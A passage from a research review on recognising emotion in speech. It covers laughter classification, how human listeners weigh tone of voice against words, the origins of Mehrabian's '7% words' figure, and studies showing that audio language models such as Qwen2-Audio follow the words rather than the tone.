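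Düsterhöft, Burkhardt and Schuller (2023), in *Happy or Evil Laughter?*, collected 90 laughs by men from YouTube videos. In half of them the man was laughing with somebody, and in the other half at somebody. The mocking laughs were higher in pitch, first formant and average intensity, but the amount of voicing did not differ significantly.

These cues are hard to combine into a rule. *The Bonds of Laughter* associates higher energy with positive laughs, but the mocking laughs on YouTube were louder on average. In RECOLA, unvoiced laughs had an average valence of 0.28, only slightly lower than the 0.31 of voiced ones. "Negative" may be too broad a category, since there is no obvious reason for a taunt and an embarrassed giggle to sound alike.

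The table lists how well classifiers have done from sound alone.

| Laughs | Choice | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted (earlier study cited by Forman and colleagues) | Joy, taunt, tickling or pleasure at another's misfortune | 84% | 25% |
| YouTube videos (Düsterhöft and colleagues) | Joyful or mocking | 70% | 50% |
| Voiced laughs in French calls (Kantharaju and colleagues) | Positive or negative | 67% | 50% |
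| Reactions to videos (Forman and colleagues) | Amused or negative | 54–59% | 50% |
| Counselling (Gupta and colleagues) | Positive, neutral or negative | 38% | 33% |

The acted laughs were by far the easiest for a machine to classify, but people identified the same four types only 44% of the time. Actors may exaggerate the differences between the types, as they do in speech. The other scores are low, and some are less impressive than they look.

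Düsterhöft and colleagues tried 18 combinations of features and classifiers, and the best reached 70% accuracy. Choosing the best of so many combinations using only 90 laughs tends to overstate accuracy. Most of the others scored below 65%, including both that used wav2vec 2.0.

The RECOLA score rose to 81% when Kantharaju and colleagues added facial movements, but it isn't clear what the classifier was distinguishing. The 62 voiced laughs had an average valence of 0.31 (standard deviation 0.13), so very few can have been rated below zero. Either there were almost no negative examples, or "negative" meant less positive than the others. Either way, the result reveals little about hostile or nervous laughter.

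Forman and colleagues tried to distinguish amused laughs from laughs that people really produced while uncomfortable or frustrated, and they describe their results as unsatisfactory. Over repeated splits of the participants, a network trained from scratch averaged 54% accuracy, and one that had first learned to detect laughter averaged 59%. The second network reached 67% on one group of test participants, but always answering "negative" would have scored 72%. The network recognised 82% of the negative examples in that group and only 30% of the amused ones.

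In the counselling sessions, the words around the laugh seemed more useful than its sound. A classifier that used the words had an average recall of 45.7%, compared with 38.1% for one that used the sound, and it found 59% of the negative laughs rather than 34%. This would make sense if people laugh in similar ways for different reasons and the conversation makes the reason clear. In the study, "I do not think I can do it" followed by a laugh is an example of a negative laugh.

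The comparison gives words an advantage, however. Gupta and colleagues defined negative laughs partly by the accompanying sentences, such as expressions of self-pity. They also labelled every word with its speaker's role, and clients produced 87 of the 95 negative laughs. A classifier could therefore improve its score by learning that clients' laughs are more often negative. The system that combined words and sound scored 46.2% overall but only about 37% for counsellors and clients separately, which suggests that it relied on this pattern.

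Human annotators also use context. For *SMILE-Next* (2026), a dataset for teaching language models about laughter, they watched a short video before assigning each laugh to one of five types. A system that receives only audio of "It is time to get ready" and a laugh has much less context.

### Was "happy" the wrong answer?

By the standard of the Aalborg study, the system made an error when it labelled laughing participants "happy", because the target was anger. But Borre and colleagues write that the participants laughed because they found it amusing to act angry on command. If so, "happy" was a reasonable description of how they felt, and "angry" would have been wrong.

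Listeners would probably have agreed with the system, because the students in Erickson's experiment reliably heard laughed words as happy. This model was trained on listeners' ratings, so it is meant to predict such judgements. It receives no information about the instructions on the participant's screen.

It is an inference that the teenagers who laughed were amused. Some teenagers said that the task felt like crossing a boundary, and a teenager who has to act furious in front of a researcher may well laugh from embarrassment. Participants marked their emotional state before the experiment and gave interviews afterwards, but the researchers report no ratings from the moments when participants laughed. Forman and colleagues collected such ratings after each video, and their participants were usually amused when they laughed. That result may not apply to the teenagers, because a funny video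 is a more obvious reason to be amused than failing to sound angry.

Whether the answer matters depends on how it is used. If a friend pretends to be furious in a voice message and then bursts out laughing, a cheerful emoji added by an app is appropriate. A customer's laugh of disbelief at a third wrong bill may sound much the same, but a system that records the customer as happy is wrong. *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments* (2026) more cautiously uses laughter to find moments that may have been happy, and lets the people who were there decide what those moments meant.

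## How human listeners weigh tone against words

Listeners supply the labels in most corpora, so whether a classifier is wrong to label an angry "Congratulations" as "angry" depends on how people would label it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge such mismatches between tone and words. Listeners often favour the tone, but this varies with their age, the language, the emotion and the exact task.

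### Rating a whole sentence

In the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES), listeners rate how strongly a speaker expresses each of four emotions. In *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language*, Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues (2019) gave a Hebrew version to 40 students (mean age 25) and 40 older adults (mean age 70).

An actress recorded sentences with angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral words, using tones from the same five categories. For example, she said "I got first place" in an angry tone. Listeners rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the speaker was angry, and in separate blocks they did the same for happiness, fear and sadness. They could therefore rate a sentence as both angry and happy, which they couldn't have done if they had to choose one emotion.

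The listeners first judged each sentence as a whole. They judged the tone alone or the words alone only later, because doing that first might have drawn their attention to one of the two. The table shows the average ratings of an emotion in the first task when only the tone or only the words expressed it.

| Listeners | Only the tone expressed it | Only the words expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 4.25 | 2.87 |
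| Older adults | 3.39 | 3.61 |

The younger adults rated the emotion in the tone 1.4 points higher than the emotion in the words. In a follow-up test, Ben-David and colleagues give slightly different averages of 4.0 for tone and 3.1 for words, perhaps because that test adjusted for the order of the tasks. The advantage may therefore be closer to 0.9 points. The older adults rated the words higher in that test, at 3.7 versus 3.2 for tone. Eighty young adults who took an earlier English version of the T-RES also showed an advantage for tone.

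The words still affected the younger adults' ratings. They rated an emotion higher when only the words expressed it than when neither words nor tone did, and highest when both did. A corpus that keeps only the majority category loses this information. If most listeners hear "I got first place" as mostly angry and a little happy, the label is "angry", and a classifier trained on it learns that the words had no effect.

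The size of the advantage also depends on the recordings. The actress's tones were probably more intense than those of everyday speech, and trained raters had picked the best examples, both of which favour tone. But the researchers gave all the recordings the same average energy and length, which removed some of the most useful evidence in the voice. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Ignoring one channel on request

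Listeners asked to judge only the tone or only the words couldn't completely ignore the other channel. For example, they rated the anger in a speaker's tone at 2.6 when only the words were angry, and at 2.0 when neither the words nor the tone was. Averaged over all the emotions and both tasks, the channel they were meant to ignore raised ratings by 0.26 points for younger adults and 0.43 for older ones. Taitelbaum-Swead and colleagues (2022) note that T-RES studies with more than 180 young listeners have found such failures of selective attention.

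These failures are reliable but small. When the other channel was neutral, emotion in the channel that listeners were meant to judge raised ratings by 3.95 points among younger adults and 2.8 points among older adults. The effect of the channel they were meant to ignore was about 6% as large for the younger group and 15% as large for the older group.

Tone and words were also about equally hard to ignore, even for the younger adults, who preferred tone when they could use both. How much a channel interferes is evidently separate from how much weight people choose to give it, and many apparent contradictions in this field come from comparing one with the other.

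Tone can affect listeners even when their task has nothing to do with emotion. In *Beyond lexical meaning*, Kim and Sumner (2017) played neutral words such as "pineapple" in an angry, happy or neutral voice, then asked listeners whether a string of letters was a real word. After an angry voice, listeners recognised a word faster the more closely it was associated with anger, as "mad" is, but they showed no such pattern after a neutral voice. The difference between the angry and neutral voices was only just significant, and a happy voice had no more effect than a neutral one, so this is modest evidence that tone influences listeners automatically.

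### When the words interfere more

A Stroop task measures interference more directly. In the original version, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue. In a version for speech, 36 Mandarin-speaking adults heard a professional broadcaster say two-syllable words with emotional meanings in a matching or conflicting tone of voice. They had to identify the emotion of either the tone or the word from seven options as fast as they could.

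Conflicting words lowered listeners' accuracy at judging the tone by 2.9 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.0-point drop in judging the words when the tone conflicted. The researchers concluded that the words were more salient. In an earlier experiment in English, with the words "mad", "sad", "glad" and "fad" spoken in four tones, conflict also made people slower and less accurate only when they were judging the tone.

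The effect in Mandarin was small, however. Participants were right 92.7% of the time overall, and the two drops in accuracy differ by only about two percentage points. When participants misjudged the tone, they chose the emotion of the word 17.4% of the time, and when they misjudged the word, they chose the emotion of the tone 11.4% of the time. With seven options, a random wrong answer on a conflicting word would match the misleading emotion one time in six, or about 17%. If the researchers counted only errors on conflicting words, the 17.4% is therefore not evidence that the words attracted wrong answers.

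Other studies of single words have found that tone dominates, including one in Mandarin with only two emotions. The number of options may explain the difference. A listener who only has to tell happy from sad can listen for a high or lively pitch and answer before the word ends. When anger, surprise and fear are also options, pitch alone isn't enough for a listener or a classifier.

Timing also complicates the evidence that tone dominates. *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing*, a 2022 study of spoken emotion words, reports faster responses and stronger brain activity for emotional tone than for emotional meaning, and concludes that tone dominates both early perception and later evaluation. But tone is audible from the first syllable, whereas a listener may need the whole word to know what it means. A faster response to tone therefore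 doesn't establish that tone would outweigh meaning if the two conflicted.

### Language and culture

In *Word and voice*, Kitayama and Ishii (2002) proposed that culture determines whether listeners pay more attention to words or to tone of voice. In what anthropologists call a low-context culture, people are expected to put their meaning into words, while in a high-context culture listeners have to infer more of it from the situation and the speaker's manner. Kitayama and Ishii hypothesized that English speakers would attend mainly to the words and Japanese speakers mainly to the voice.

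Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003), in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, used a Stroop task and found that Americans had more trouble ignoring the words, while Japanese participants had more trouble ignoring the tone. They also found that people in the Philippines who spoke both Tagalog and English were biased towards tone in both languages, which suggests that the difference comes mostly from culture rather than language.

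Children show a similar difference. In *Take your word or tone for it?* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2021), 121 European American and 120 Chinese children aged 4 to 9 judged the pleasantness of either a spoken word's meaning or its tone while ignoring the other. The Chinese children paid more attention to tone.

The Mandarin experiment with seven emotions doesn't fit this account, since its participants were Chinese and the words interfered more. Young English speakers who took the T-RES favoured tone, but this need not contradict the American results. T-RES participants judged whole sentences freely, so Americans could find words hard to ignore and still trust the tone when asked what a speaker feels.

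How well listeners know the language also matters. In two experiments, Japanese participants heard an angry, happy or sad voice say "I'm angry", "I'm pleased" or "I'm sad" in Japanese, English, Khmer or Swedish. They relied strongly on the voice in the three foreign languages and less on it in Japanese. They didn't understand the Khmer or Swedish words, so they had little else to judge by. The English result is more informative because English was their second language and the sentences were simple. Words seem to have less influence when listeners know the language less well, even if they understand what the words mean.

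This is a reason to be cautious with labels from non-native speakers of the recording's language. These annotators may follow the tone of a conflict utterance more often than native speakers would, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

How much the words matter also depends on the emotion in the voice. In *Recognizing Emotion from a Speech*, Kikutani and Ikemoto (2019) reported three experiments in which conflicting words had almost no effect when the voice was sad but a noticeable effect when it was happy or angry. This may be because anger and happiness both make a voice louder and higher, so listeners use the words to tell them apart, while a sad voice is harder to mistake for either. But this explanation is incomplete, because people, unlike simple classifiers, can usually tell anger from happiness by voice alone.

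### From childhood to old age

Young children tend to rely more on words than on tone. In one of four studies by Friend and Bryant (2000), children of 4 and 7 gave more weight to the words when the two disagreed, while 10-year-olds gave more weight to the tone. All three age groups seemed to average the two channels, so the weights changed with age but the children still used both. The age at which this shift happens is uncertain, because in another of the studies children aged 7 to 10 favoured the words.

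Younger children seem able to hear emotion in a voice even though they favour words. Another team filtered speech so that children could hear its melody but not the words, and found that monolingual and bilingual children recognised the emotion equally well. With clear speech, the bilingual children were better at using tone. The monolingual children could evidently interpret tone, but gave it less weight when they could also understand the words.

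The T-RES results suggest that people give more weight to words again in old age. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a grandfather whose granddaughter says "I feel wonderful today" on the phone in an angry voice. Someone her own age would hear mostly anger, but her grandfather might hear as much happiness as anger, or even slightly more happiness.

Part of this difference may come from hearing rather than from how older people weigh the evidence. The researchers adjusted the volume to each person's hearing, but ageing also makes it harder to detect some of the fine differences in timing that convey tone. Even when only the words or only the tone carried emotion, the older adults recognised it slightly better from words. If tone gives them weaker evidence, it is reasonable for them to rely on it less.

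Ben-David and colleagues suggest that the grandfather may misinterpret what his granddaughter means. This is plausible, but the T-RES can't confirm it, because its sentences were spoken by an actress who combined words and tones on request. The researchers don't treat any rating as right or wrong. Their results show that the two age groups hear the same sentence differently, but not which group would better understand a real granddaughter.

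### Where "7% words, 38% tone" comes from

A popular claim is that only 7% of a message is in the words, with 38% in the tone of voice and 55% in the face. Without the face, tone would carry 38/45, or 84%, of the weight. If this were true of people in general, a classifier that nearly ignored the words would be close to human.

The numbers come from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* describes both. In one, two speakers recorded nine single words in positive, neutral and negative tones. Three words were positive ("honey", "thanks" and "dear"), three neutral ("maybe", "really" and "oh") and three negative ("don't", "brute" and "terrible"). Listeners judged the speaker's attitude towards an imagined other person. Those who had to consider both the word and the tone relied mainly on the tone.

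The other experiment used only the word "maybe". Participants heard it in three tones, paired in every combination with photographs of three facial expressions. The face had a larger effect than the voice. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, notes that the participants were 37 women, all psychology students.

Mehrabian combined the two results in a single equation:

$$\text{Total liking} = 0.07\,\text{verbal liking} + 0.38\,\text{vocal liking} + 0.55\,\text{facial liking}$$

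No experiment compared face, voice and words at once. The comparison of face with voice must come from the "maybe" experiment, where the word never changed, so its effect could not be measured. The comparison of voice with words must come from the other experiment. Combining the two in one equation assumes that voice is equally important in both experiments.

The weights also depend on the materials. A single word such as "oh" conveys little about a speaker's attitude, and the speakers deliberately varied their tone, so tone could influence the ratings far more than it could with full sentences. Corpora with fixed sentences, such as RAVDESS, have a similar limitation.

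Taken literally, the equation absurdly implies that, with a neutral face, a faintly friendly tone would make any threat or insult sound friendly overall. If each kind of liking runs from −1 to 1, the most hostile words possible contribute −0.07, while a voice with a warmth of just 0.19 contributes slightly more than +0.07.

In the T-RES results for younger adults, the emotion in the tone scored 3.25 points above the bottom of the rating scale and the emotion in the words 1.87. That is a ratio of less than 2 to 1, compared with more than 5 to 1 in the equation. The comparison is crude, since the T-RES measures four emotions and the equation only liking, but it shows how much the balance between tone and words can change when listeners hear whole sentences.

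In *Silent Messages*, Mehrabian states that the equation applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes. He also told Lapakko that it would be absurd to apply the 7% to a message about which drawer holds an eraser. Few people who repeat the figures mention this limit. When Lapakko searched the web for them in January 2007, 75 of the 79 relevant pages he examined repeated them without question, and 63 presented them as a fact about communication in general.

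Even when speakers are expressing feelings, the figures are an unreliable basis for judging a classifier. They come from isolated words and concern whether a speaker seems to like somebody, which is closer to valence than to a choice between emotions such as fear and anger.

### Which listeners should a classifier match?

A classifier that labels "I feel wonderful today" as "angry" when it is said in an angry voice matches the younger adults who took the T-RES, but not the older ones, who on average gave slightly more weight to the words. Labelling by voice is fairly likely to match listeners when a sad voice says cheerful words, but less likely when a happy voice says angry words. Developers who want to match human judgement therefore have to decide whose judgement to match, and collect those people's ratings of utterances whose tone and words conflict.

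A single label is a poor target for utterances whose words and tone conflict. If 60% of listeners answer "angry" and 40% answer "happy", a classifier that gives anger a probability of 60% describes their judgements better than one that gives it 100%, though both score the same on accuracy. Jing and Laban point out that people find it hard to judge whether words and tone conflict, so annotators can't always identify these utterances.

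The right human comparison for a classifier also depends on the instructions listeners receive. A classifier that always follows the tone is more one-sided than people who judge a sentence as a whole, but it resembles people told to judge only the tone. In the Mandarin experiment with seven emotions, the reported averages imply that participants given this instruction were right about 91% of the time when the word conflicted with the tone. The task was made easier by practice beforehand and by the researchers' choice of recordings with easily recognisable tones. Still, people can largely ignore the words when asked to, so it is reasonable to expect the same of an audio language model given the same instruction.

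## Classifiers and audio language models when tone and words conflict

People can largely ignore a speaker's words when an experimenter asks them to. Corrêa and colleagues gave four audio language models the same instruction, but the models' answers still followed the words. An acoustic classifier's answers for the same clips followed the tone, although only about half of them were right.

### One sentence in four tones

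OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences for this test, which Corrêa and colleagues call EMIS. Some name an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some only imply one ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night"), and the rest are neutral. Each of three speech synthesisers (CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2) produced every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones, for a total of 1,248 clips. The synthesisers copied each tone from about 30 seconds of acted speech in ESD, the corpus whose speakers repeat the same texts in every emotion.

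Of the four audio language models, SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio date from 2024, and DeSTA2 and Audio Flamingo 3 from 2025. The acoustic classifier was a version of emotion2vec that Corrêa and colleagues had fine-tuned on part of ESD. The table shows how often each system's answer matched the voice and how often it matched the words, with ranges covering the three synthesisers.

| System | Voice label, emotion named | Word label, emotion named | Voice label, emotion implied | Word label, emotion implied |
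|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 25.6% | 95.5–97.4% | 25.0–30.1% | 89.1–91.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.0–28.8% | 93.5–100% | 30.1–37.8% | 66.0–82.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 25.6–26.2% | 96.7–99.3% | 29.4–30.1% | 69.2–75.6% |
| SALMONN | 26.9–28.9% | 80.2–89.6% | 25.6–33.3% | 21.1–30.1% |
| Acoustic classifier | 48.0–52.5% | 26.9–31.4% | 46.1–53.2% | 30.7–33.3% |

A program that only read the transcript would score 25% on the voice labels, even if it misread the sentence, because it would give all four versions of the sentence the same answer and be right about one. Audio Flamingo 3 scored like such a program on the StyleTTS2 clips that name an emotion, with 100% on the words and 25.0% on the voice. DeSTA2's 25.6% is 40 clips out of 156, one more than the program would get.

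The classifier's word-label scores, which are slightly above 25%, don't show that it used the words. The sentences that name or imply an emotion are all angry, happy or sad, so a system that ignored the words and never answered "neutral" would match their labels a third of the time by chance. The classifier rarely answered "neutral". It gave that label to only 1–9% of the clips with neutral words, although a quarter of those clips had a neutral tone.

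SALMONN's answers matched the emotion in the words only when the words named it. When the words implied an emotion, its answers matched both the words and the tone at rates close to chance. It labelled 71–92% of the neutral sentences "neutral", so it may often default to that answer when it finds no emotion word.

DeSTA2 and Audio Flamingo 3 recognised the tone somewhat better when the words were neutral. They matched the voice on 30–41% of these clips, compared with 47–50% for the classifier. Qwen2-Audio stayed at 21–27%.

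Corrêa and colleagues also compared the influence of tone and words over all the sentences and all four models. They used Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the two were unrelated, $n$ is the number of answers (4,978), and $k$ is the number of emotions (4). V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.08 between the models' answers and the tone, and 0.65 between their answers and the words. Both associations were statistically significant, so tone affected the answers, but only very slightly.

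### How clearly the clips express the tone

These scores are informative only if people can hear the intended tones. Forty listeners identified the tone in 62.0% of the F5-TTS clips, 58.1% of the CosyVoice2 clips and 39.4% of the StyleTTS2 clips, compared with 70.8% of the real recordings from ESD. The StyleTTS2 clips are therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognise emotion from tone. But the language models scored about as low on clips from the other two synthesisers, so unclear voices can't be the main reason for their low scores.

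The classifier scored about 50% on the StyleTTS2 clips, better than the human listeners. It had an unusual advantage because ESD supplied both its training examples and the voices that the synthesisers copied. It may have learned how these particular actors perform anger, for example. Corrêa and colleagues included the classifier to check that the clips contained the intended tone. Its scores are good evidence that the clips did, but weaker evidence that acoustic classifiers in general can recognise tone when the words conflict with it. On Peng and colleagues' conflict benchmark, a classifier based on HuBERT scored only 32.9%, compared with 80.1% on ESD.

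### Neutral words, sarcasm and wordless sounds

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested newer models on recordings of real people. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions:

- neutral words in an emotional voice, from acted corpora such as RAVDESS and CREMA-D
- words and voice that broadly agree, from corpora such as IEMOCAP and MELD
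- sarcastic lines from television shows, in which words and voice conflict
- wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs

They evaluated six models, but one, Qwen3-Instruct, accepts only text. The other five date from 2025, and the table gives their accuracy from audio alone.

| Model | Neutral words | Agreement | Sarcasm | Wordless sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
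| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| *Uniform guessing* | 12.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| *Always the commonest label* | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

When these models were given only the neutral transcripts, they correctly answered "neutral" 81–97% of the time. When they were given audio of the same kind of sentence in an emotional voice, the best of them identified the emotion about a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still labeled many of the emotional recordings "neutral". Adding the written transcript to the audio raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%.

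Chen and colleagues conclude that neutral words bias the models towards "neutral". That is probably part of the explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered "neutral" for most of the wordless sounds. A model that defaults to "neutral" when it can't interpret a voice would produce both results. The low scores on wordless sounds therefore indicate a weakness in recognising emotion from sound, not a preference for words. They are also hard to judge without a human comparison, since people can find a laugh or a sigh ambiguous out of context too.

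For sarcasm, no model did better from audio alone than a program that always gave the commonest label. This comparison is a little harsh, because the models didn't know which label was commonest. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the score each model would get if someone shuffled its answers at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$ and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this was 22.5%, well below its actual 36.9%, so its answers did depend on the recordings. For Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the two figures were 31.0% and 36.0%.

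When given audio, the models labelled many of the sarcastic lines "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the specific emotion. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect the conflict between tone and words without identifying the emotion behind it. But the tone may not explain the change in answers. The text-only questions asked about the meaning of the words and the audio questions asked about the voice, so the different wording could also have changed the answers.

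Other results suggest that models of this kind can sometimes recognise tone very well. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio identified 85.7% of the emotions in RAVDESS but only 37.0% in ESD. The words give no clue to the emotion in either corpus. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen2-Audio's training data included RAVDESS or something like it. Success on one acted corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret unfamiliar voices.

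### Why audio language models follow the words

Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from how developers build these models. Developers usually start with a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, then adapt it to audio with a much smaller set of recordings. Before the audio training, the model has already learned a lot about which emotions go with "trapped" or "congratulations", but it has far less opportunity to learn which go with a breathy voice or a falling pitch. A model whose likelihood ratios are far from 1 for words and close to 1 for tone would follow the words when the two conflict, even if it combined the evidence correctly.

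The audio encoder could also be responsible, since many of these models use Whisper, which was trained mainly to transcribe speech, or an encoder derived from it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) cites a study by Pang and colleagues in which the encoder's deeper layers lost much of the vocal detail and the language model did not use what remained.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, found that less information about speaking style was lost in the encoder. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. A simple classifier using the later encoder layers of four models identified the style with 82–85% accuracy for speakers it had not trained on, compared with 14.3% by chance. The models were Whisper-large-v2 (2022), Qwen2-Audio (2024), Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) and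 Chroma-4B (2026).

Whisper has no language model attached, so Koduru and colleagues asked only the other three models to describe the speaker's tone. Qwen2-Audio named the right style 19.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the simple classifier's, because the classifier was trained on the seven labels and the models had to describe the tone in their own words. But the classifier could still identify the style about 80% of the time from the later layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, so the information was still there and the problem was in how the model used it.

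To measure what the answers depended on, Koduru and colleagues calculated a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, e)}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the tone the model named, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A ratio near 1 means the answers depended mostly on the sentence. The ratio was 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" for all seven speaking styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

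Qwen2-Audio named the same tone for all seven versions of a sentence only 31% of the time, so its 97.7% figure does not mean that the words determined that share of its answers. Something in the sound often changed its answer, but not in a way that matched the style. The ratio also tends to be too high for every model, because there are many more sentences than styles. Koduru and colleagues checked this by grouping the sentences into seven topics, and the difference between the two Qwen models remained.

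Qwen2.5-Omni is an exception to the general pattern. It recognised whispering 94% of the time and laughing 85%, but sadness only 30%. Koduru and colleagues attribute its better use of sound to its training, which included generating speech as well as text. Learning to produce a suitable tone of voice could help a model keep track of tone. However, Chroma also generates speech, and its answers still followed the words. The two Qwen models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so the cause is uncertain.

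Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, isolated one possible cause more cleanly. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks and changed only the form in which each copy received the speech. One copy received a transcript followed by numbers for the length, pitch and energy of each word. Two others received the compressed speech codes used by the voice models Moshi and GLM-4-Voice. They then gave the models acted emotional recordings and measured how much more probable a word such as "sad" became when the recording expressed that emotion.

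With the explicit numbers, the probability rose by about 22% for sadness and excitement and by 1–7% for happiness, anger and neutral speech. These increases are relative, so a 22% rise would take a probability of 10% to about 12%. With Moshi's codes, only sadness produced a clear rise, of about 17%. With GLM-4-Voice's codes, sadness raised the probability by 3% and the other emotions had almost no effect. The form of the input matters, but even the best version learned only a little about emotion from audiobooks. The finding may not apply to models such as Qwen2-Audio, which receive the encoder's vectors directly instead of codes.

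Developers may not notice these weaknesses because a model can pass many tests of audio understanding without using the audio. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) proposes repeating a test without the recordings and measuring how much of the original accuracy remains. Jing and Laban report a similar comparison for emotion. With a simple prompt, GPT-audio scored 59.7% on MELD from the transcripts alone and 58.0% with the recordings added. On eNTERFACE'05, where each sentence belongs to a single emotion, it scored 84.7% from the transcripts and 87.3% with the recordings added. Developers who test on either corpus therefore have little incentive to improve a model's use of tone.

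### Tracing a false claim through Qwen2-Audio

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, examined a model's internals to find out how text overrides sound. They built 3,594 test items from RAVDESS and a corpus of sarcastic television clips. In the conflicting items, the prompt contains a written claim that contradicts the recording, for example that an angry speaker is cheerful or that a woman's voice is a man's. In EMIS, by contrast, the speaker's own words conflict with the tone.

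The table shows the emotion results for the six models tested. The first percentage is accuracy from audio alone, where chance is 12.5%. The second is how often the model accepted the false claim.

| Model | Year | Correct from audio alone | Accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audex | 2026 | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2024 | 54.1% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2025 | 50.4% | 68.8% |
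| SALMONN | 2024 | 15.0% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2025 | 13.5% | 93.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 2025 | 9.9% | 78.3% |

The last three models could hardly identify the emotion even without a misleading claim, so they had little acoustic evidence to override. For Phi-4, this fits the earlier finding that almost no emotional prosody can be recovered from its encoder. The first three models identified the emotion at least half the time from audio alone, but usually gave the wrong answer when the prompt contradicted the recording. A model that accepts written claims 98.7% of the time gives its acoustic evidence almost no weight. Accepting a claim can still be reasonable, since a user who describes a speaker as cheerful may know more than the recording reveals.

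For sarcasm, the models accepted the false claim only 21–65% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues left sarcasm out of their analysis of the mechanism because the sound alone often didn't determine the correct answer.

Banerjee and colleagues traced the mechanism only in Qwen2-Audio. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the encoder's thirteenth layer onwards, and this information still reached the language model. That result is for gender, not emotion, but Qwen2-Audio's 54.1% accuracy from audio alone shows that some emotional information reaches the language model too. The researchers then estimated that the parts of the network that handled text contributed about 18 times as much to the answer as those that handled audio.

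Multiplying the audio signal by five inside the network didn't change how often the model accepted the false claim, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary items from 100% to 10%.

Banerjee and colleagues had more success when they weakened the text. A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of positions, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier ones. They first blocked the position that produces the answer from drawing on the false claim. This made no difference, and the model still accepted the claim 98% of the time. The answer position could still get the information from the positions in between, which had already copied it.

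Preventing every position after the claim from drawing on it raised accuracy on the conflicting emotion items from 0% to 53%, but lowered accuracy on items without a conflict from 100% to 37%. A milder version, applied only to the middle layers while the model wrote a free description, reduced the share of descriptions that named the false emotion from 100% to 38%, and half of the descriptions named the true one. Accuracy on items without a conflict rose from 77% to 90%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 38% runs from 21% to 57%.

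In this model, the acoustic evidence reaches the language model but has little effect on the answer. This is because the false claim spreads through the positions that follow it. The fix depends on the claim being separate from the recording. In an angry "Well done", the words and the tone occupy the same audio positions, so blocking those positions would remove both.

### Conflict in ordinary recordings

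Jing and Laban took a different approach and measured how much words and voice disagree in existing corpora. Their score starts with the distance $d$ between an utterance's word position and its voice position on the scales of valence, arousal and dominance. They assume that these distances come from a mixture of two bell curves, one for utterances that agree and one for those that conflict. The score is the probability that the distance belongs to the second curve:

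$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{w_2 f_2(d)}{w_1 f_1(d) + w_2 f_2(d)}$$

Here $f_1(d)$ and $f_2(d)$ are the heights of the two curves at distance $d$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of utterances that belong to each curve.

They then tested whether a higher score made errors more likely. Their main model was gpt-audio-1.5, used in June 2026 on recordings from eNTERFACE'05, MELD and CMU-MOSEI, a set of opinion monologues from online videos. The table gives the factor by which the odds of an error changed when the score rose by one standard deviation, after adjusting for the emotion, the length of the utterance and several other differences.

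| Corpus | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 | 1.20 |

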